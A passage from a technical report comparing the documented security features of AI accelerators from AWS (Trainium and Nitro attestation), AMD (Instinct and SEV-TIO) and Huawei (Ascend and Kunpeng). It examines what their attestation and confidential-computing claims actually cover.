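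*Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement by AWS researchers, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, gives 330,000. The proofs cover the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS intends to extend them to the engine's other major parts. They assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, so they can't establish what happens inside an accelerator. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

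It is unclear whether the engine protects any Trainium customers yet. Saidi says it is available on instances that use Graviton5, Amazon's latest CPU. AWS says Trainium uses Graviton as its host CPU but does not specify the generation.

### From enclaves to whole instances

All of this protects customers from AWS and from one another. In 2020, AWS introduced Nitro Enclaves for customers who also want to protect data from their own administrators. An enclave takes some of an instance's CPU cores and memory and isolates them. It has no network connection, permanent storage or login, and exchanges data only with the instance that created it. It can also obtain a signed attestation and use it to get a decryption key.

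Enclaves don't suit large AI models because enclaves run only on the CPU and lack the storage and network bandwidth these models need. In a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS product manager William Yap explained that adding accelerators, storage and networking to an enclave would have made it very similar to an ordinary instance. So AWS left enclaves as they were and brought their attestation to ordinary instances.

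AWS (2025) made EC2 instance attestation generally available on 23 September 2025, with support that includes "instances with AI chips and GPUs". It builds on NitroTPM, a 2022 feature that gives each instance its own Trusted Platform Module (AWS, *Announcing the general availability of NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot*, 2022). EC2 instance attestation added a way to build machine images with a known hash, a signed document that holds all the evidence, and a link to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS).

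### Releasing model weights to a Trainium2 instance

Suppose a developer wants to let a hospital run the developer's model on a Trn2 instance the hospital rents, but not copy the weights. Attestation lets the developer tie the decryption key to a specific set of software.

1. The developer builds an attestable machine image, a copy of everything the instance will run. It contains a minimal version of Linux, the Trainium driver and the program that runs the model. The developer leaves out every means of logging in, makes the file systems read-only, adds a firewall, and allows only authenticated requests. The build tool then produces reference values for the image. In reality these are 384-bit hashes, but here they are 41 and 17.
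2. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, and encrypts the data key under a master key in KMS. The policy on the master key allows decryption only for an instance that can prove the values 41 and 17.
3. The hospital launches a Trn2 instance from the image. As it boots, NitroTPM hashes the boot programs into its platform configuration registers (PCRs). PCR4 should end up at 41 and PCR12 at 17.
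4. The instance creates a temporary key pair and requests an attestation document that includes the public key. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document.
5. The instance sends KMS the document and the encrypted data key. KMS checks that the signature comes from a genuine Nitro System, and compares the registers with the policy.
6. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again for the instance's temporary public key. Only that instance can read the result. It decrypts the weights and loads them into the Trainium chips.

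PCR4 holds a hash of the boot programs, and those programs contain hashes of the software they are allowed to load, so PCR4 covers the whole image. If a hospital administrator adds a remote login, PCR4 changes and KMS won't release the key. PCR12 covers the command line that the boot program receives, so the administrator can't get around this by starting the same programs with different options.

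Every software update changes PCR4, so the developer has to update the policy too. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* offers an alternative in which the developer signs each image and the policy checks PCR7, a hash of the rules about which signatures the instance accepts. The policy can then stay the same when the image changes. But older images signed with the same certificate still pass, including any with security holes, which is the rollback problem again, now in the customer's software. AWS leaves the customer to solve it by issuing a new certificate, rebuilding the images and changing the policy.

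AWS also leaves the isolation to the customer. Its *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* calls NitroTPM and attestable images "building blocks". Someone still has to inspect the image to confirm that it cannot leak the weights.

### What the signed document covers

The NitroTPM attestation document has no field for an accelerator's serial number, firmware version or certificate, or even for the instance type. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists the fields it does have: an identifier for the hypervisor module that issued it, the time, the registers, the certificates, and optional space for a public key, a nonce and up to 1,024 bytes of the customer's own data.

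The registers don't appear to measure Trainium's firmware. PCR0 and PCR1 normally record a machine's earliest boot code, which on EC2 belongs to AWS. AWS sets both to constants so that it can update this code without breaking customers' policies, but this also means customers can't see the updates. PCR2 covers "extended or pluggable executable code", which by the usual convention means code from plug-in cards that the CPU runs during start-up. That would not include firmware running on the accelerator's own processors, and AWS does not connect the register with Trainium.

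| Component | What checks it at start-up | What the signed document contains |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's operating system, Trainium driver and model program | The boot programs, using hashes inside the image | A hash, through PCR4 and PCR12 |
| AWS's early boot code | Nitro Controller | Constants |
| Nitro Hypervisor | Nitro Controller loads a known-good copy | An identifier and a signature, but no documented hash |
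| Nitro card firmware | The cards' own secure boot | Nothing documented |
| Trainium firmware | Not documented, possibly the Nitro Controller | Nothing documented |
| Identity of the Trainium chip | Not documented | Nothing documented |

In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, Yap said that NitroTPM measures "everything about that EC2 instance" and that the AI chip is inside the instance's protected boundary. Being inside the boundary means that the chip is isolated, because the hypervisor gives it to one customer and keeps the others out. It doesn't mean that the measurements include the chip. The attested image does contain the Trainium driver, so a verifier can tell which driver the host loaded. If that driver also sends code to the chip, the image's hash covers the copy in the image but not what the chip then runs.

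A customer could go a little further without help from AWS. A program in the attested image could read the chip details available from the driver and put them in the 1,024 bytes of free space. The signature would then prove that known software had reported those details, but not that the chips had supplied accurate information. That might be enough for bookkeeping, but a doctored accelerator could defeat it.

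Support also varies by generation. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trn2 and Trn2u, but not Trn1 or Trn3. The Trainium entries did not change between April and July 2026, by which time Trn3 had been on sale for seven months. The list does not support the claim by speakers at the 2025 talk that attestation worked on all of AWS's instance types.

### The 2024 plan for end-to-end encryption

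AWS had made a more ambitious promise in April 2024. Its blog post *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS* set out three principles for AI infrastructure: the cloud provider must have no access to customers' AI data, customers must be able to lock their own staff out of that data, and the hardware must encrypt every link between accelerators that someone could reach from outside.

AWS said the Nitro System already met the first principle and enclaves met the second, but only for work on the CPU. It planned to extend the enclaves' "end-to-end encrypted flow" to accelerators. A customer would prove to KMS what software was running, receive a key, and load the decrypted data into the accelerator without exposing it to anyone. AWS named Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell as the first chips to support this, because both "offer secure communications between devices". AWSInsider's *How Nitro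 System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* reported the plan at the time.

About half of what was announced is verifiably available. The exchange with KMS works on Trn2 through EC2 instance attestation, which came 17 months after the announcement and covers a whole instance instead of an enclave. For the other half, the encrypted links, AWS has not documented which of Trainium2's links are encrypted, where the keys come from, or whether the protection includes the PCIe connection to the host. Trainium2 may have all of this, but a customer's only evidence is the one phrase from 2024, and nothing in the attestation document would confirm it.

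The links matter even more for Trainium3. AWS describes a full Trn3 system, or UltraServer, as 36 servers with four chips each. All 144 chips exchange data through Amazon's own NeuronLink connections and NeuronSwitch chips. As with Ironwood's cables, a large model's intermediate results travel over these links, which someone in the data centre could presumably reach. The Nitro cards encrypt traffic on EC2's ordinary network, but NeuronLink is a separate path between the accelerators. These links need their own encryption under AWS's third principle.

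Three recent descriptions of Trainium systems mention no security features. AWS's product page, *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*, gives NeuronLink's speed as 2 terabytes per second per chip and covers memory, number formats and energy efficiency. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a system that pairs Trainium3 with a second chip for fast text generation. The two chips pass a conversation's data back and forth, which creates one more link to protect. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports gains in speed, memory and efficiency for Trainium4.

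| Generation | Status in December 2026 | Instance attestation | Security features documented in the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 | In service | Not on AWS's list | None |
| Trainium2 | In service | Yes, since September 2025 | "Secure communications between devices", without details |
| Trainium3 | In service since December 2025 | Not on AWS's list as of July 2026 | None |
| Trainium3SR | Limited preview | Not documented | None |
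| Trainium4 | Due in the second half of 2027 | Not documented | None |

"None" here means that AWS has published nothing. It would be odd for a large modern chip to have no secure boot, and Annapurna already builds it into its Nitro chips. Trainium may have fused keys and signed firmware that AWS sees no commercial reason to advertise. Google has at least stated that Ironwood has a root of trust, but nobody outside Amazon can tell whether Trainium even has an identity key.

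### The claim of no operator access

AWS's main security claim is that no AWS operator has any mechanism to access an instance or the data that customers send to an accelerator. It has written the restriction on operator access into its service terms, so customers could hold AWS to it in court.

NCC Group, the firm that later examined Google's Private AI Compute, reviewed the Nitro design in 2023. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the seven claims the firm examined. Three are that AWS employees cannot log in to a host, read customers' stored data or read their encrypted network traffic. Three more are that administrative commands cannot reach customers' content, always require authorization and always leave a log entry. The seventh is that hosts run only signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee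 can install code directly. "As a matter of design," NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

The review is evidence from outsiders that a dishonest employee would find it hard to abuse their position. But it covered the architecture, and a sound design can still have flaws in its code. None of the seven claims mentions accelerators. The review also predates Trainium2, which AWS was calling "upcoming" in April 2024, as well as instance attestation and the Isolation Engine.

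The claims also don't rule out action by AWS as a company. AWS writes and signs the hypervisor and runs the service that deploys it. It could choose, or be ordered by a government, to sign a version that copies customers' memory and install it while their instances are running. Customers' registers would not change, because they don't measure the hypervisor, and the altered hypervisor would sign the attestation documents. NCC Group reached a similar conclusion about Google.

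Anyone can download AWS's root certificate and verify a document, and a developer who doesn't want to rely on KMS can run a separate key service and do the comparison there. But AWS still signs the document, and it instructs verifiers to switch off the usual check for revoked certificates, so they have to rely on expiry dates to retire a stolen signing key. TPU 8tx users depend slightly less on one company, because AMD makes the CPU that protects the host's memory. With Trainium, Amazon designs the accelerator, the Graviton host and the Nitro hardware, runs the data centre, and signs the evidence.

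Many people also use Trainium without renting an instance, by sending requests to models on Amazon Bedrock, which runs some of its work on Trainium3. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* extends the promise of no operator access to the software that runs models on Bedrock. Companies that supply models to Bedrock cannot see users' data either, because the models run in an account that only Bedrock controls. On Bedrock, AWS also chooses the image and knows its hash, which was the developer's role in the hospital example.

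### Trainium outside AWS

Amazon will soon no longer operate every Trainium chip itself. Chief executive Andy Jassy said in October 2026 that customers kept asking for Trainium outside AWS and that Amazon intended to offer it by the end of 2027, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) adds that Jassy expects a multibillion-dollar business. Faisal's *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia* (2026) reports that Amazon will sell complete systems first and is already testing Trainium in data centres it did not build, with other makers' network equipment.

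It is not public whether those systems will include Nitro hardware. The closest precedent is Outposts, the racks that AWS installs in customers' buildings. On Outposts, the Nitro Controller needs an additional part, a Nitro Security Key, to unlock its encrypted drive. The racks therefore keep Nitro's secure boot, but their instances cannot obtain a signed attestation document because, according to AWS's requirements, NitroTPM doesn't work on Outposts.

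If Amazon sells Trainium without Nitro, the buyer's own server will have to do everything Nitro does now, and any evidence about the accelerator will have to come from the accelerator itself. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) says the sales will begin with Trainium3, for which AWS has not documented instance attestation or any security feature in the chip.

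## What security features do AMD's Instinct accelerators ship with?

Google and Amazon can protect their chips partly by controlling the building, network and software around them, but AMD sells its accelerators to other companies and gives up that control on delivery. DataCentreNews UK lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies that AMD expects to deploy its newest system, the Helios rack. AMD doesn't sell the rack itself, and its MI400 series page describes Helios as a reference design that other manufacturers build and sell under their own names.

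AMD makes Instinct accelerators, other companies operate them, and the data often belongs to a third party, such as a hospital that rents the chips from a cloud company. The hospital wants proof that the cloud company can't read its records. AMD is well placed to vouch for the machine because it doesn't run the data centre, but it can only do so through the features it built into the accelerator and the CPU beside it.

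### A security processor inside the accelerator

AMD puts a small security processor in its chips, separate from the main cores. In its EPYC server CPUs, AMD calls it the AMD Secure Processor. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) says every EPYC has one. It acts as the CPU's root of trust, keeps encryption keys away from the main cores, and runs the firmware behind SEV, AMD's system for confidential virtual machines.

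AMD's accelerators have their own security processor, called the Platform Security Processor in the open-source Linux driver. The driver relies on it to check and load firmware for the rest of the chip. AMD's architecture paper on the MI455X, the main chip of the MI400 series, describes a "silicon root of trust" on the accelerator that keeps untrusted firmware from running and supports SPDM, the protocol for device identity. The paper does not cover how the chip gets its secret key, whether anyone keeps a copy of the key, or which firmware stages the chip measures.

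In AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025), security architect Nathan Nadarajah traces GPU security hardware to the early 2000s, when GPUs began decoding high-definition films and had to guard them against unauthorized use. Cloud gaming later required isolating users who shared a GPU, and AI brought valuable models that needed protection from theft. The film protection is a precedent for governance because it enforced a copyright owner's rules on a chip that somebody else owned.

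### Three generations compared

AMD's security claims have grown with each generation. The MI350 series followed the MI300 and includes the MI350X and MI355X, for eight-accelerator servers, and the MI350P, a card that fits an ordinary server. The newest part is the MI455X, which AMD lists with a launch date of 23 July 2026.

| Feature | MI300 | MI350X and MI355X | MI350P | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
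| Secure boot | General statement | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Secure update and recovery | – | Documented | Documented | Not claimed |
| DICE identity and attestation | – | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| SPDM | – | Not claimed | Not claimed | Documented |
| Partitions for separate tenants | Documented | Documented, up to 8 | Documented, up to 4 | Documented, up to 8 |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | – | Documented, no method named | Documented, no method named | Documented, AES-256-GCM |
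| Admission to a confidential virtual machine | – | Not claimed | Not claimed | Announced |
| Encryption of the accelerator's own memory | – | Not claimed | Not claimed | Unclear |

"Not claimed" means AMD leaves the feature out when it lists the part's security features. A dash means AMD's material on its later chips doesn't show whether the MI300 has the feature. AMD doesn't publish lists of missing features, so neither entry proves that a feature is absent. The MI455X, for example, almost certainly has some form of secure update, since its predecessor does.

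The MI300 is the hardest to rate. When the MI300 generation was current, Nadarajah named secure boot and a silicon root of trust as foundations of AMD's GPU security, but did not say which chips had them.

An AMD brochure lists "Device Secure Boot" and "Secure Update & Recovery" for the MI350 series, and AMD says that together they ensure only trusted firmware runs. Recovery normally means that a chip can replace damaged firmware with a good copy. The brochure does not mention anti-rollback, so it is unclear whether an owner can reinstall an older signed version. Anti-rollback matters more for AMD than for Google, which can refuse to give work to a TPU with outdated firmware. AMD cannot do this to a chip in somebody else's data centre, so it depends on the chip to reject the old version.

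The brochure also lists "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which verifies that the GPU is authentic. DICE derives a chip's keys from a secret fused into it and a hash of its firmware. AMD does not explain "platform-level". The MI350X comes on a board with seven others, and if one identity covers the whole board, a verifier might not notice that someone had swapped a single accelerator. In a July brochure on Helios, AMD (2026) writes "device-level" instead, which could be a real improvement or just a change of wording.

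The same Helios brochure lists "runtime attestation". This might detect an attack on the firmware after start-up, which an ordinary measured boot would miss, but AMD does not say what the chip measures while it runs or how often.

### Separating tenants from one another

The accelerators in all four columns of the table support partitioning, which lets one accelerator serve several customers. The MI455X has eight compute chiplets and 432 GB of memory. At start-up, the operator can leave it whole or divide it into two, four or eight parts. With eight parts, each customer gets one chiplet and 54 GB. AMD describes nearly the same arrangement for the MI350 series and the MI300X in its paper on the MI350's architecture.

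A PCIe standard called SR-IOV makes each part of an accelerator look like a separate device. The host's driver keeps control of the "physical function", the interface that manages the whole accelerator, and assigns "virtual functions" to customers' virtual machines. Nadarajah says AMD was the first GPU vendor to support SR-IOV.

Partitions protect customers from one another but not from the operator, whose software created the partitions and still runs the physical function. AMD's brochures tend to list tenant isolation next to confidential computing, but tenant isolation does little for a hospital that distrusts its cloud provider.

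### How SEV-TIO admits a device

AMD addresses the threat of an untrusted operator with SEV-TIO, which handles the host's side of bringing a device into a confidential virtual machine. The device must support TDISP, the PCIe standard for this purpose. AMD explains how the parts fit together in a 2023 white paper, but cautions that the paper describes design goals and that products may differ.

Suppose the hospital's confidential machine is number 7 on its server and wants to use an accelerator.

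1. The hypervisor finds that the accelerator supports TDISP and asks the CPU's Secure Processor to contact it. The Secure Processor and the accelerator open an encrypted SPDM session and use it to agree on keys for the PCIe link. The hypervisor has to carry their messages back and forth, because it controls the mailbox between them. It can lose a message, but it can't read one or alter it unnoticed.
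2. The hypervisor assigns the accelerator to machine 7. The Secure Processor tells the accelerator to lock its security settings.
3. Machine 7 obtains the accelerator's certificates, its measurements, and a report on how its registers appear in memory. It can judge them itself or send the certificates to an outside service that decides which devices to trust. The measurements may show, for instance, whether the firmware is recent enough.
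4. Machine 7 controls the accelerator by reading and writing certain pages of memory, so it has to know that these pages really lead to the accelerator. It compares them with the report, looking for gaps, a wrong order, or pages that lead to some other device. It then has the Secure Processor mark each page as validated.
5. The Secure Processor tells the accelerator to start.
6. At machine 7's request, the Secure Processor completes the accelerator's entry in the Secure Device Table, which records which virtual machine each device works for. The hypervisor can't write to this table.

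From then on, the accelerator can use machine 7's private memory directly. Each time it requests a page, a part of the CPU called the IOMMU looks up the accelerator in the Secure Device Table and the page in a second table that records each page's owner. The IOMMU allows a request for page 500 if it belongs to machine 7, but refuses one for page 501 if that belongs to machine 9. Without SEV-TIO, the IOMMU would refuse both, because it treats every request from a device as if the hypervisor had made it.

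The validated marks defeat a subtler attack, in which the hypervisor redirects one of the control pages to its own device after step 4 to collect whatever machine 7 writes there. Changing the page's entry clears the mark, and the hypervisor cannot set it again. Machine 7's next attempt to use the page causes an error, and no data leaves.

The hypervisor can still take the accelerator away at any time without machine 7's cooperation, because it needs to be able to recover hardware from a crashed machine. Before anyone else can use the accelerator, it has to erase machine 7's data, so the operator can interrupt the hospital's work but should learn nothing from doing so.

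### Linux support

SEV-TIO also needs both the host and the virtual machine to run an operating system that can carry out these steps. Most AI servers run Linux, whose developers are adding support in four phases.

| Phase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Encryption of the PCIe link, on the host only |
| 2 | Locking and accepting a device, and reading its interface report |
| 3 | Direct access to private memory and private control pages |
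| 4 | Checking the device's certificates and measurements |

In December 2025, Williams asked for the first phase to go into Linux 6.19 (*PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, 2025). The request included only one of three vendors' versions, AMD's. Williams pointed out that link encryption is useful even on its own, because it may stop someone from recording traffic by inserting a device into the connection. But the request contained only a skeleton of the later phases.

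AMD's code for the second phase followed on 25 February 2026. In the patch series *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), an administrator inside the virtual machine locks a device with one command and accepts it with another. Under this plan, Linux would be able to accept a device two phases before it could check the device's certificates and measurements. That order suits developers, who need a working connection to test. Customers would need the last phase too, because accepting a device without checking its identity offers little protection against a dishonest operator.

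In February 2026, a customer could not have set up the full procedure with standard Linux. However, a cloud company can run a modified version, and AMD publishes its unfinished host code for anyone to try. Kardashevskiy mentions test devices but does not identify any as an Instinct accelerator.

### Does "confidential AI" include the accelerator?

AMD uses the phrase "confidential AI" for several products. For products before the MI400 series, the evidence suggests that the phrase means a protected CPU with an ordinary accelerator attached.

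In a May data sheet for the MI350P, AMD (2026) promises that "sensitive data stays private and encrypted" while in use if the card is paired with an EPYC 9005 CPU. In the technical part of the same document, AMD attributes this to SEV, which protects the CPU's memory, and does not mention TDISP or any protection for data in the card's 144 GB of memory. AMD would have good reason to mention TDISP if the card had it, because the EPYC 9005 already supports the host's half of TDISP, depending on the platform and the device.

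Without TDISP, a confidential virtual machine has to pass data to the card through a bounce buffer, which is safe only if the data is encrypted and the card can decrypt it. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs can do this. AMD could in principle have built something similar into the MI350P, but it has not said that it did. A hospital that relied on the data sheet might reasonably think its records were safe on the card, but AMD's documentation supports that only for the CPU.

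AMD makes more careful claims elsewhere. It defines confidential computing on its confidential AI web page as protecting data "while it is being processed in the CPU", and calls extending this protection to accelerators a "key challenge" that TDISP should solve. Nadarajah said in March 2025 that Instinct accelerators were "advancing" towards confidential computing.

The MI455X, part of the MI400 series, is the first Instinct accelerator that AMD explicitly says can work as a device inside a confidential virtual machine. In its public-sector paper of April 2026, three months before the launch, AMD states that the series extends the trusted area to the GPU through TDISP. In the architecture paper, AMD adds that the MI455X supports a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area, with trusted I/O.

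It is unclear whether any customer can use confidential computing on Instinct accelerators yet. AMD's public-sector paper lists confidential virtual machines from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which rely on SEV in the CPU, but does not name any that includes an Instinct accelerator. (Google's TPU 8tx also uses an AMD CPU to protect the host, but the accelerator is Google's.) AMD expected Helios to reach customers in volume in the second half of 2026, so a service with confidential Instinct chips could appear soon or may already exist privately. The architecture paper and launch announcements include no set-up guide, performance figures for confidential mode, or independent test. Nvidia publishes set-up guides and confidential-mode performance figures for its GPUs.

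TDISP and its link encryption, IDE, are PCIe standards, but the MI455X connects to its host through Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link. It uses PCIe or another standard, UALink, for network cards. AMD presumably has a way to run TDISP over Infinity Fabric, and the "universal link encryption" in the Helios brochure may include the host link, but AMD has not described either. Infinity Fabric also lets the CPU read the accelerator's memory and keep copies in its own cache. Some mechanism has to stop the hypervisor from using the same route, and it is unclear what that mechanism is.

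The Helios brochure lists "memory encryption" but doesn't specify whether it means the accelerator's memory or the CPU's, which SEV encrypts anyway. TDISP requires a device to keep a customer's data away from the host's software, but the device can do that by controlling access, without encryption. The accelerator's memory sits inside the chip's package, as a TPU's does, so access control alone may be enough unless an attacker can open the package.

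### Encrypted links between accelerators

Each MI455X chip has 36 Ethernet-based links to other MI455X chips. A cryptographic unit in the link hardware can encrypt the traffic with AES-256-GCM, a widely used standard that hides the data and adds a tag that reveals any change to it. AMD says that when a confidential machine uses several accelerators, its protected area automatically extends to all of them. Google and Amazon have not published anything this specific about the links between their accelerators.

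The encryption is optional, so an operator could presumably leave it off for speed. AMD says the encryption maintains high performance but gives no measurements. A customer would want the attestation to include whether encryption is on, but AMD does not document whether it does.

AMD refers to "Infinity Fabric Link security" in its MI350 series brochure and says on the product page that the accelerators "encrypt GPU communication". It doesn't name the encryption method or explain who holds the keys. Each MI350X or MI355X connects directly to the other seven accelerators in its server, so these links are short and stay inside the server.

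### The Helios rack

In a Helios rack the links are longer and pass through more equipment. The rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators in 18 trays, each with one EPYC CPU. Copper cables at the back connect every accelerator to 12 Ethernet switches, and all traffic between accelerators goes through one of these switches. If two accelerators encrypt their traffic end to end, the switches carry only ciphertext and need not be trusted. If each accelerator instead shares a key with the switch, the switch handles the data unencrypted. AMD (2026) used the phrase "encrypted GPU-to-GPU links" when announcing the MI400 series, which suggests end-to-end encryption but does not confirm it.

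The answer matters because each pair of switches is managed by its own computer, with an AMD Ryzen CPU and a boot drive. Each compute tray also has a management module with a separate network connection. Someone has to check the firmware on all of these. A complete rack also has 144 or 216 network cards, depending on the configuration, for traffic to other racks. The accelerators exchange data with these cards directly, so a confidential machine that spans several racks needs protection there too. AMD says its network cards support trusted I/O, which would let a confidential machine check them the same way it checks an accelerator.

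An operator can divide the rack among customers in "virtual pods" of 4 to 72 accelerators, which don't have to be adjacent. This isolates customers on the network, much as partitions isolate them inside a chip. The operator's software sets the boundaries, so a customer who doesn't trust the operator would also need the encryption.

In its announcement of the Helios rack, AMD (2026) mentions only "defense-in-depth rack-scale security features", which is far vaguer than its technical papers. The vagueness may partly reflect how AMD sells Helios. In a brochure for buyers, AMD invites manufacturers to create their own versions and large cloud companies to adapt the design to their data centres. Racks from different manufacturers might therefore have different management modules, board controllers and firmware around the same accelerators. If so, the root of trust inside the MI455X would be one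 of the few security parts a verifier could expect in every rack.

AMD notes that server makers or cloud providers must enable Infinity Guard, its package of CPU security features that includes SEV. The brochure also recommends Helios to governments and companies that want control over their operations, their "security posture" and the location of their hardware. AMD therefore leaves much of the security configuration to the operator, even though a confidential machine is supposed to protect data from the operator. Attestation can reveal that the operator has left a feature off, but only if the accelerator and the CPU include that setting in the data they sign.

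## What security features does Huawei document for Ascend?

Unlike AMD, which sells accelerators to companies that build the rest of the system, Huawei makes nearly the whole system, including the Ascend accelerator, the Kunpeng host CPU and the server's management controller, and rents it out through its own public cloud. Its security documentation is extensive but easy to misread. Much of it covers Kunpeng and applies to Ascend only indirectly, and the most thoroughly described protection for an Ascend chip is a research prototype.

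### The root of trust in Ascend

The main public source on Ascend itself is a security white paper published in September 2025 (Huawei, 2025). Huawei says that its accelerators, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), and the management controllers in its servers each have a built-in root of trust that supports secure boot and DICE. After start-up, Ascend can also keep measuring important files, access rules and the accelerator's running state, and report the results through remote attestation.

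Huawei doesn't say which Ascend generations have these features. It also doesn't explain how each chip gets its secret, whether anyone keeps a copy, or how the chip rejects older signed firmware.

The white paper also lists four pieces of firmware and software that have passed Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories test security products. They passed at levels 4 and 5 out of 7. The certificates may apply mostly or entirely to the host rather than the accelerator, because one of the four is the management controller's software, and Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, a page about Kunpeng, lists the same four.

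### Isolation inside the accelerator

Huawei calls confidential computing on Ascend "NPU TEE" (trusted execution environment). According to Huawei, a "TEE extension component" sets aside private memory on the accelerator and blocks the host from reading it. The host's operating system, drivers and administrators are outside the protected area. If a hospital sends patient records to a model, the private memory holds the records, the model's weights, every intermediate result and the answer. The accelerator erases the hospital's data before starting work for another customer. Developers can keep using common AI software such as PyTorch without changing their models.

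This is roughly what Nvidia offers on its GPUs, and more than Google or Amazon has documented inside its own accelerators. But Huawei gives few details of how it works. It is unclear whether the extension component is a circuit or firmware, whether the accelerator encrypts its memory, and what its measurement report contains beyond "the NPU identity and security status".

A second feature, Privacy and Model Confidential Computing (PMCC), scrambles weights and requests so they stay unreadable in host memory, in accelerator memory and on the links between chips. The accelerator generates and stores the secret values that control the scrambling. A scrambled model runs only on a chip with the matching values, which ties the model to particular hardware. PMCC includes functions for registering, replacing and revoking these values. Huawei reports a slowdown of less than 1% for scrambling requests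 alone, and about 5% when the weights are scrambled too.

Those figures are low because the accelerator computes directly on the scrambled data, with a few extra operations before and after. Ordinary encryption would not allow this. The protection is therefore only as strong as the scrambling method. Huawei has not published that method in the white paper, so customers cannot judge how hard the scrambling would be to undo.

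### What Kunpeng adds

Huawei is much more specific about its CPUs. Each Kunpeng processor has a root public key and a secret root key in its fuses. It also has a hardware security module, a small protected processor that handles keys. Huawei's *Measurement Startup* describes this module as the root of trust for confidential virtual machines. The module measures the security firmware as the server starts and keeps the result in its own memory. When a customer's virtual machine starts, the system measures the machine's kernel and start-up settings. It combines the reports of both measurements into one token for a remote verifier.

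Kunpeng has two ways to run a confidential virtual machine. Arm designs the architecture that Kunpeng uses and has a standard for such machines, CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture), but Arm servers on the market in 2025 lacked the full hardware for it. Huawei therefore built virtCCA, which imitates CCA using an older Arm feature, TrustZone. TrustZone divides a CPU into a normal world and a secure world that ordinary software cannot enter, and virtCCA runs confidential machines in the secure world. Huawei's *Introduction* to virtCCA, for a newer model of the Kunpeng 920, lists remote attestation, memory encryption based on the hardware root key, and direct connection of PCIe devices. The newer Kunpeng 950 supports CCA itself, and Huawei's *Introduction* to the CCA version lists similar features.

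### Connecting an accelerator that has no security of its own

Connecting devices directly matters most for Ascend. TDISP, the standard AMD follows, requires the accelerator to prove its identity and encrypt its side of the link. Huawei argues that this slows adoption because the CPU, the accelerator and the bus between them all need new hardware. Its alternative, Confidential Device Assignment (CoDA), is implemented entirely on the CPU's side.

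1. The host switches the device into the secure world. A circuit called PCIPC, in the part of the Kunpeng chip that controls PCIe, then blocks ordinary host software from reaching it.
2. The CPU's memory management unit for devices, the SMMU, uses a separate address table for the device. This table is in the secure world, so the hypervisor can't change it.
3. The confidential virtual machine uses the device directly, with its normal driver. The device can read and write the machine's private memory but nobody else's.

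The first version could only isolate everything behind one PCIe port. A later version can give a confidential machine one slice of a shared device, while the host's driver still controls the device as a whole.

CoDA works with accelerators that have no built-in support for confidential computing. In an earlier release, Huawei listed two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the L20, as verified to work with CoDA, and the A100 has no confidential mode. CoDA protects existing accelerators without redesigning them, by changing the host.

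However, Huawei's documentation states that virtCCA's passthrough "does not support device authentication", so the confidential virtual machine can't verify that the accelerator is genuine. If an operator replaced the Ascend card with a board that answers the driver in the same way and records everything it receives, PCIPC would shield that board from the host's software as it would the real card, and the virtual machine would send it the patient records. The white paper also says that CoDA doesn't need the device to encrypt or decrypt anything. If so, data must cross the PCIe connector unencrypted, and someone with a probe could copy it there. CoDA therefore protects much less well against a dishonest administrator who can open the server than against one who has only software access.

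Support for Ascend is also narrow. Huawei's *Change Description* for version 25.3.0 of its Kunpeng software announces passthrough to a single Ascend 310P, a chip for running models rather than training large ones. For the newer Kunpeng 950, Huawei's *Specifications* list network cards, solid-state drives and cryptographic hardware as supported devices, but no Ascend accelerator.

### Product, design and plan

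Passthrough to the 310P is the feature most clearly available in a product, because release notes list it with a version number. Most of the other features appear only in the white paper, which says that some of what it describes may not be included in the product a customer buys.

| Feature | Where it sits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Passthrough to one Ascend 310P | Host | Released |
| Root of trust, secure boot, DICE | Accelerator | Described as built in, generation not named |
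| NPU TEE | Accelerator | Described as existing, generation not named |
| PMCC | Accelerator and software | Described as existing, with overheads |
| One protected area across Kunpeng and Ascend | Both | Described as a platform, without part numbers |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Accelerator and network | Design, with a version for Huawei's newest link planned |
| Joint attestation of CPUs and accelerators in Huawei Cloud | Cloud | Planned |

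The best evidence that NPU TEE is in use comes from Celia, Huawei's phone assistant. Huawei says a cloud model handles requests that are too demanding for the phone, and that it does so inside Ascend's confidential area. Like Google's Private AI Compute, the system uses anonymous tokens and a relay that hides the user's address. A cloud server must pass attestation based on a Trusted Platform Module before it can receive data. That module is in the server, so the check may cover only the host. Huawei does not say that the phone, or anyone else, also checks evidence from the accelerator.

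Huawei Cloud's other servers use a system called QingTian, which closely resembles Amazon's Nitro and also provides isolated enclaves on the CPU. Huawei plans to extend these enclaves to accelerators under the name xEnclave. Each accelerator would first have to prove its identity and measurements, and the customer could then check the whole group at once.

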